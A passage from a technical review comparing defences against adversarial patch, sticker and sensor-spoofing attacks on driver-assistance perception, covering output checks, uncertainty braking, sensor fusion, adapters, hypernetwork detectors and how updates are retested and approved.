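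With two lane lines and 20 images a second, a 5% rejection rate makes the checker discard a real line twice a second. The planner could fill a gap of one or two images from earlier ones, so this does less harm than an alarm that brakes the car. But several rejections in a row would leave the planner without a line. At a 1% rejection rate, the checker misses 49.6% of the noise attacks designed to fool it but still catches at least 90% of the patches.

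These are offline results for one lane model, and a better attack might do more damage. The step that straightens the line provides no usable gradient, so Xu and colleagues attacked the lane model and the checker separately, and they suggest a joint attack as future work. The checker can't recover the real lanes once an attack has replaced them, and they call the safest response "an open question".

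### Braking when confidence drops

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a response to attacks on an older version of openpilot. The network in that version output the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted path, with a confidence score for each line. The planner averaged all three, giving a line more weight when its confidence score was high.

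Using the network's confidence to decide which outputs to rely on made one attack worse. A long patch on the road, disguised as dirt, lowered the network's confidence in both lane lines. The planner therefore relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had bent to one side.

Jiao and colleagues used the drop in confidence as a trigger for more cautious driving. The method works as follows.

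1. **Estimate the uncertainty.** The software runs a perception network 20 times on the same image, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. It adds this variance to the noise that the network estimates in the data.
2. **Narrow the lane.** It moves each lane line inwards by its uncertainty. Distant points are less certain, so the permitted area narrows into a triangle ahead of the car.
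3. **Plan a path.** It gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. If the total uncertainty is 3 for the left line and 1 for the right, the left line gets a weight of 1/4 and the right 3/4. It then mixes in openpilot's original path, with less weight the lower the confidence.
4. **Use recent images.** It plans from the most confident perception result of the last seven images, or 0.35 seconds.
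5. **Brake.** It slows the car hard towards a minimum speed.

In closed-loop simulation at 20 metres a second, the attack pushed the car running the original openpilot 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave its lane. With the new method, the car moved 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. The method reduced the deviation by 55% to 91% across the patch settings.

The brake is also the method's main weakness, because confidence could drop in snow or where the paint has worn away, and the car would then brake hard with no attacker present. Jiao and colleagues found that the car stayed centred in unattacked simulations, but they do not report how often it would brake unnecessarily on difficult roads. They also do not test a patch designed to bend the path while keeping confidence high, which would never trigger the method. With the 20 runs, their computer processed only about 20 images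 a second and had no capacity left for other software. Since *openpilot 0.11* no longer steers by lane lines, the planner would need a new design.

### Emergency braking and the driver

Many cars already have protections that do not depend on detecting an attack, such as automatic emergency braking and an attentive driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these work with openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. The car drove at 50 miles an hour towards slower traffic in six situations, such as another car cutting in or the vehicle ahead stopping suddenly.

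They added errors to the network's output, of the size that earlier studies had measured, rather than showing patches to the camera. One error made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away, and another altered the steering curve by 3%. The simulated driver reacted 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. Without any protection, all the attacked runs ended in a collision or a lane departure. The table gives the percentage of these accidents that each kind of protection prevented.

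| Protection | Distance error | Steering error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver and command limits | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Emergency brake using the attacked distance | 19 | 40 | 26 |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100 | 41 | 42 |
| Driver, command limits and brake with its own sensor | 100 | 53 | 52 |

The emergency brake's sensor made the largest difference. The brake starts when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. A car travelling at 15 metres a second and closing at 2 metres a second would start braking at a gap of 7.9 metres. If an attack adds 38 metres to the measured gap, the calculated time is still 19 seconds when the cars touch, so the brake would not start.

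The 100% result probably makes the brake look better than it is, because its settings make it act early. At 50 miles an hour behind a car doing 30, it would apply 90% of full braking at a gap of 53 metres. Many drivers would call that a false alarm, and the study does not count unnecessary braking in runs without an attack. About a tenth of openpilot's runs with no attack and none of these protections ended in an accident, so the attacks did not cause every accident in the table.

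The steering error was harder to correct because the car left its lane quickly. Drivers who reacted in 1 second prevented 78% of these accidents, compared with 40% for drivers who took 3.5 seconds. Emergency braking helped in some runs by stopping the car before it crossed the line, but it does not correct the steering.

The protections could also interfere with each other. When both errors were present, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding command limits and emergency braking reduced this to 50–52%. Chen, Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the emergency brake, which had priority over the driver and could prevent a steering correction.

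Their figures do not fit that explanation well. The driver with command limits but no emergency brake prevented only 38%, and adding the brake raised the figure. The conflict may therefore come from how the simulation combined the limits with the driver's actions, although the limits made little difference when only one error was present. Chen, Xiao and colleagues did not test the driver and brake together without the limits, which would have helped settle the question. They also note that real drivers may not follow the simulated driver's fixed rules.

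### Comparing the camera with radar and lidar

Radar measures distance with radio waves and lidar with laser pulses, so a printed pattern that misleads a camera need not affect either. But the car must use the second sensor to check the camera, because averaging their readings keeps part of the camera's error. If the camera has a weight of 0.2, as in the earlier radar example, and an attack makes a car 15 metres ahead appear at 49 metres, the averaged distance is about 22 metres.

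A check could ignore the camera whenever its distance differs from the radar's by more than a set limit. With typical errors of 2 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar, the difference has a typical error of 2.2 metres, and a limit of three times that would be 6.7 metres. An attack that adds 34 metres to the camera's distance would exceed this limit, while one that adds 6 metres would pass but shift the weighted average by only 1.2 metres.

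This check would also raise false alarms. If the errors follow a bell curve, ordinary readings differ by more than 6.7 metres in 0.27% of images, or about 190 images an hour. Real sensors can disagree more often, because wood is almost transparent to radar and lidar detects dark or shiny objects poorly. Using the radar for a single image would do little harm, but braking at each disagreement would be harmful.

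Feeding several sensors into one network gives weaker protection. Transfuser uses lidar as well as cameras, yet its driving score fell almost to zero when Sahu and colleagues altered only the camera images. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a way to attack such networks through the camera alone, even though lidar contributes more to their distance estimates. Training rewards a network for accurate answers on ordinary data and does not require it to reject a sensor that contradicts the others.

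Lidar can also be the weak point. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that adds a few dozen false lidar points in line with a real object. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so its image does not contradict a false object in front of or behind the real one. The attack required no knowledge of how the perception algorithms worked, and it compromised all eight in the study, including five that combined camera and lidar.

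One object can also mislead several sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) attacked both sensors with an object shaped so that the car would fail to detect it and drive into it. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports a success rate of over 90% for this attack across different objects and fusion methods, including tests with 3D-printed objects and real sensors. It also describes an object that targets three sensors, with smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch for the camera and a reflective surface for lidar.

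Checks that compare sensors also depend on accurate timing. The survey by Li and colleagues describes an attack in which delaying lidar data by one frame cut a 3D detection score by 88.5%.

These attacks are harder to carry out than putting a printed sticker on a sign, so a second sensor still makes attacks more difficult. It helps most with distances and obstacles. Neither radar nor lidar can read a speed-limit sign, so a car has to check the number against its map or its own earlier readings.

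### Why stickers often fail on real sign readers

Cars already on sale resist many attacks that work on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years on the roof of a car park. They used three published methods and two research networks to design printed stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the camera. In 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, the car always displayed the sign correctly. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies' tests on networks the attacks were not designed for.

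The two stickers that worked were both on stop signs, fooled the same car, and succeeded in all three attempts. An attacker targeting a particular car model could buy or rent that car and try stickers until one works, so the low average is less reassuring than it looks.

One reason for the failures may be that cars store signs they have read. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps an object for about three seconds.

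This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car needs one second to read and store a sign, the sign is in view for $n$ seconds, and an attack works in each second with probability $x$. If the seconds are independent, the probabilities of success are

$$\text{hiding a sign: } x^n \qquad\qquad \text{faking a sign: } 1-(1-x)^n .$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. To hide a sign, the sticker has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after one correct reading. A fake sign has to work only once, because the car then remembers it until it has passed the fake sign's stored location.

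Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to measurements of printed attacks on research networks. One hiding attack worked in 57% of images on average, but its calculated success against a car with memory was 6.6%. Another method, tested on networks it was not designed for, had a calculated success of 12% for hiding signs and 64% for faking them. They did not test fake signs on the four cars.

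Memory cannot fully explain why the stickers failed. The one car without memory also read every stickered stop sign correctly, and the car that two stickers fooled had memory. Differences between the research networks and the cars' own networks probably matter too.

The low test speed also made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 miles an hour, but only about 3 seconds at 35 miles an hour. By the formula, a sticker with an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it throughout fewer than 1% of slow approaches, but about half of the fast ones.

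Some stickers make a car mistake one sign for another, as McAfee's strip of tape did when it made a car read 35 as 85. The effect of memory on these attacks depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps the first reading, the sticker has to work only when the sign is far away. If a later reading replaces the earlier one, the sticker has to work only just before the car passes. Wang, Xie and colleagues left this kind of attack for later study.

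## Can a smaller change avoid full retesting and approval?

Output checks don't change the network's weights, but they often can't recover the right answer. Retraining can improve the answers, but engineers then have to retest the network and perhaps seek approval. Researchers have proposed much smaller changes. An adapter adds a small set of weights to the fixed originals, and a generator produces altered copies of the network while the car drives. Both take less work than full retraining, but they justify lighter testing only if their effects on driving are also small.

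### What an adapter adds to a layer

A typical layer in a large vision network multiplies a list of 768 numbers by a matrix $W$ with 768 rows and 768 columns, which holds 589,824 weights. An adapter of rank 8 leaves $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Training adjusts only the matrices $B$, which has 768 rows and 8 columns, and $A$, which has 8 rows and 768 columns. Together they hold 768 × 8 + 8 × 768 = 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the number of weights in the layer.

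The product $BA$ still has an entry for every weight in $W$. If $B$ is the column (1, 2, 3) and $A$ is the row (2, −1, 1), these six numbers produce a matrix of nine nonzero entries. So an adapter has few trained numbers but changes almost every weight in the layers it covers.

An adapter limits how a layer's output can change. For an input $x$, it adds $B(Ax)$ to the output, where $Ax$ is only eight numbers. If all eight are zero, the output stays the same. An adapter could therefore leave the output unchanged for ordinary images and alter it only for attacked ones, but standard training does not enforce this.

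Engineers can add $BA$ to $W$ before sending the update, so that the network runs as fast as before. If they keep the adapter separate, the layer needs about 2% more multiplications, but the car can switch the adapter off and recover the original network exactly. A merged network must be converted to 8-bit numbers again, which can erase the adapter's smallest changes. With the step of 1/127 from the earlier example, weights of 0.300 and 0.303 both become 0.2992.

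### One adapter for each attack

Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, propose using adapters like security updates for ordinary software, adding one for each newly discovered attack. They trained two image classifiers, with 86 and 88 million weights, on cropped photographs of road signs. They then froze the weights and trained a separate adapter of rank 16 against each of five attacks. The table gives the percentage of signs that the smaller classifier identified correctly.

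| Adapters | Ordinary signs | AutoAttack | Square sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74 | 73.65 | 89.14 |
| Trained on AutoAttack | 98.99 | 97.92 | 93.57 |
| Trained on square stickers | 98.98 | 75.38 | 98.45 |
| Five trained separately, then averaged | 59.30 | 53.97 | 52.31 |
| Five trained in sequence | 99.42 | 98.37 | 98.70 |

Neddo and colleagues report 99.7% fewer trained weights than ordinary adversarial retraining, training up to 15 times faster, and a gain of up to 24.09 percentage points in accuracy under attack. They give no timings for the speed claim. They trained their adapters for 4 passes through the data and the retrained networks for 12, which would explain a threefold speedup.

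An adapter mainly protects against attacks like the one in its training data. The sticker adapter barely helped against AutoAttack. Averaging all five adapters ruined the classifier's accuracy even on ordinary signs, probably because their changes interfered with each other. Training each adapter on top of the previous ones avoided this, but if a manufacturer then withdrew the second adapter, the others would be left in a combination that nobody had tested.

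*Elytra* tested only offline, on digitally altered cropped images, so its results don't cover printed stickers, closed-loop tests or tests in a car. Neddo and colleagues also computed the attacks against the classifier without its adapter. The attacks seem to have been weak, because the classifier still read nearly three quarters of the signs, while AutoAttack at this strength usually leaves an undefended image classifier with almost no correct answers. Hu and colleagues' infrared experiment better shows what an attacker who knows about the update could do, because a redesigned patch undid most of the protection from the adapters.

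### A new detector for every image

In 2019 Song and colleagues had each car retrain its own copies of the network so that attackers could not study them in advance. *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (2025) replaced the retraining with a generator that produces new lidar detectors when the car needs them. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to camera images, with a new set of detectors for each image.

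For each image, AdROD uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. A standard hypernetwork for the object detector YOLO-small would need 635 million weights. Wu and colleagues' version needs about 10 million because it outputs only thin rank-4 matrices, like those in an adapter.

1. The software draws a list of random numbers.
2. The hypernetwork turns them into thin matrices and adds the products to the factory weights.
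3. The same random numbers determine how the software shuffles the pixels within each block of 4 by 4. Each generated detector has learned to read images shuffled in its own way.
4. The software repeats this for up to ten detectors and combines their results with those of the factory detector.

A patch that hides an object from one of the hypernetwork's detectors often fails on the others. Since the attacker can't know the random numbers used to generate a detector, the patch has to work on almost any detector the hypernetwork might produce. Wu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork only on ordinary images, so it does not depend on examples of a particular attack.

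The AdROD tests used a printed patch on a real stop sign, with a camera approaching from 20 metres. Between 8 and 4 metres, the unprotected detector missed the sign in every frame. With ten generated detectors running all the time, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach. The sign appeared smaller in recordings from a vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. In those recordings, patches succeeded in 72% to 76% of frames without AdROD and 22% to 35% with it.

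An adversarially trained detector did slightly better than AdROD on stop signs, the objects attacked during its training. But patches hid people from that detector in 65% to 68% of images, compared with 9% to 17% for AdROD. Both lost about the same amount of accuracy on ordinary images.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers. The patch's success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. This result may overstate the defence's strength. Patches optimised against ten generated detectors fooled even the unprotected detector only 22% to 33% of the time, so the search for a good patch had probably failed. An attacker who searched longer might do better.

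Running ten detectors takes too long for a car. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots, the always-on version processed 5.4 images a second. A second version follows each object from frame to frame and generates detectors only when an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames. It then runs them one by one until it finds the object again. This version processed 68.7 images a second without an attack and 13.9 during one. The slower rate, about 72 milliseconds an image, meets the 100-millisecond deadline that Wu and colleagues use but not openpilot's 50-millisecond deadline. *ARES* similarly uses a fast, less secure mode by default, because detection with proven robustness is too slow for a car's deadlines.

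In a closed-loop simulation, a car had to stop at a sign with a patch on it. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at up to 35 kilometres an hour. At 40, the version with the alarm occasionally missed one, and it missed more when perception slowed to 5 or 10 images a second. The simulation covered only one situation at town speeds. AdROD also does nothing against fake objects, and the alarm never sounds for an object that the patch has hidden from the start.

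### Does a small change need less evidence?

Training fewer weights takes less computation, but it doesn't necessarily make the effect on driving smaller. The AutoAttack adapter in *Elytra* must have changed the classifier's answer on at least 24% of the attacked signs. The small translation layer that Li, Xiao and colleagues added after a change of perception network raised the driving score from 34.76 to 89.88 out of 100. If a few weights can improve driving this much, they could presumably worsen it as much. An adapter trained for signs can also change the network's output for cyclists, as full retraining can.

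An adapter can also disrupt the components around the network. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that an update can invalidate a monitor's calibration or break compatibility with a filter. The lane checker described earlier, for example, was trained on the old network's output. The survey recommends testing the updated network together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

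Lighter testing is much easier to justify for a module that acts only when an alarm sounds, because the car's commands are otherwise unchanged. Engineers can replay recordings of the old approval tests and, if no alarm sounds, show that the module would have changed nothing. They cannot do this with an adapter, because it slightly changes the network's output on almost every image.

The earlier limit on the new crash rate also becomes easier to use, because the manufacturer can count alarms in shadow mode instead of deciding which differences between two networks are serious. If one alarm in a thousand caused a crash, the manufacturer in the earlier example could accept 38 alarms per million miles.

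This limit holds only if the module does not disturb the car in other ways. ISO 26262 requires evidence of "freedom from interference", meaning that one program must not corrupt another's memory or take its processing time. AdROD could fail this test because, if it reacts to an object that isn't there, it may run all ten detectors without finding anything, which takes about 185 milliseconds an image. A car at 30 metres a second travels 5.6 metres in that time. Wu and colleagues explain how such false activations end but don't report how often they occur. An attacker could also cause them deliberately, so a count from ordinary driving would be too low.

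Generated detectors leave engineers with no fixed network to test. The always-on version uses 720,000 new detectors an hour at 20 images a second. If engineers tested a million of them and found no serious fault, up to three in a million could still be faulty, which is about two faulty detectors an hour. Combining ten detectors does not remove such faults, because AdROD keeps a confident detection even if only one detector reports it. Engineers could at least reproduce a fault by recording the random numbers.

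### Is an added module a safety-relevant change?

Under UN Regulation 156, adapters, filters and monitors are all software, so adding one is an update that the manufacturer has to assess. The assessment is easier if the module raises no alarms in the approval tests, because the old results still apply. If the module responds to an alarm by braking or switching off lane-keeping, it changes the car's functions, and the manufacturer probably has to contact the approval authority. A module that only writes a log affects safety only if it delays another part of the system.

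The safety case needs revision too. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists new safety mechanisms among the reasons to update a vehicle's safety argument, which must remain valid while cars are on the road. AdROD's hypernetwork is easier to register than Song and colleagues' retrained copies. Every car would have the same factory weights and hypernetwork, so the manufacturer could identify them with a single checksum. But the safety case would have to justify the range of detectors that the hypernetwork could generate.

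### Reusing evidence from before the change

After a change, engineers usually either keep all their old driving evidence or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a method in between. An assessor states a few beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

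Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that a car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios and wants to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 20% of the probability lies just above 1 in 1,000. The car then completes 200 scenarios without a failure. A car with the lower failure rate would do so 98% of the time, and one with the higher rate 82% of the time, so the assessor's confidence becomes

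$$\frac{0.8\times0.98}{0.8\times0.98+0.2\times0.82}\approx 83\%.$$

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add test results from before the change and assume the assessor is 90% sure that the change left the car at least as safe. In their example, 1,000 earlier scenarios without a failure raise the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. They estimate that these scenarios replace about 120 new ones. Further old scenarios add little, because the assessor's beliefs limit the confidence. Their figures may be somewhat too high, since the worst case above satisfies all their conditions but gives 83% rather than 84.4%.

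They list retraining and software updates among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but their example covers only a change of season, from winter to summer, and they leave software updates to later work. The 90% belief would be hard to defend after adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It would be easier to defend for a module that acts only when an alarm is raised.

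Engineers can also organise the safety case so that they only have to revise the parts a change affects. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes an analysis to identify those parts and applies its framework to an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. The analysis would probably save little work for that system, because one network does most of the driving.

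### Approving a kind of change in advance

A regulator could approve a planned kind of update before the manufacturer makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration has guidelines for doing this with medical devices (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025, *Provably Safe Model Updates*). The manufacturer has to show beforehand that the planned updates will be safe. UN Regulation 156 covers less, because the authority approves the manufacturer's update procedure but not a particular kind of change.

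Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a range for each weight within which the network is proven to keep a stated accuracy, whatever the update. Suppose a network answers "stop" when $2w_1 + w_2$ is above 1. Its weights are 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 1.5. If each weight may move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, so no update within these ranges can change the answer. The method makes the ranges as wide as the accuracy target allows and pulls back any update that goes outside them.

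An engineer could confine an adapter to such ranges, but the method is far from covering a car's perception model. The calculated limits become looser with each layer, which leaves the early layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small networks and, in larger ones, changed only the last layer. The guarantee covers average accuracy on a chosen kind of data, so individual predictions can still change, and it does not cover closed-loop driving. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to networks that choose actions, which is closer to driving.

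*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of networks that predict how a scene will develop, finds little direct evidence that anyone can automatically re-certify a system that keeps changing. It also notes that a successful update does not show that the earlier safety claim still holds.

### Four kinds of defence compared

The table compares the four main kinds of defence. The run-time figures for filters and patch finders come from Wu and colleagues, who ran both with the same detector. The retesting and approval entries are judgements based on the rules and arguments above, because nobody has put all four kinds of defence through that process for one car.

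| | Full retraining | Adapter | Image cleaning | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training cost** | High: three days on eight processors for UniAD | Low: up to 15 times faster than retraining, by its designers' account | None for simple filters, high for diffusion models | None, or a small separate network |
| **Run-time cost** | None | None once merged | Filters and patch finders make detection take 1.1 to 6.7 times as long; diffusion models take 0.2 to 2 seconds an image | About 0.2 to 3 milliseconds an image for small networks |
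| **Retesting** | Everything the network affects | Everything the network affects | Everything the network affects, because cleaning alters every image | The alarms, the car's response and the timing |
| **Approval** | Manufacturer reviews every approved function that uses the network | Same as retraining | Same as retraining | Easier if no alarm occurs in the approval tests, harder if the response changes a function |
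| **Adaptive attacks** | Mixed: UniAD kept much of its protection | Weak in the infrared test | Weak for simple filters, better for diffusion models, proven for masks up to a set patch size | Lane checker caught 90% of adapted noise attacks; a brake with its own sensor does not depend on the camera |
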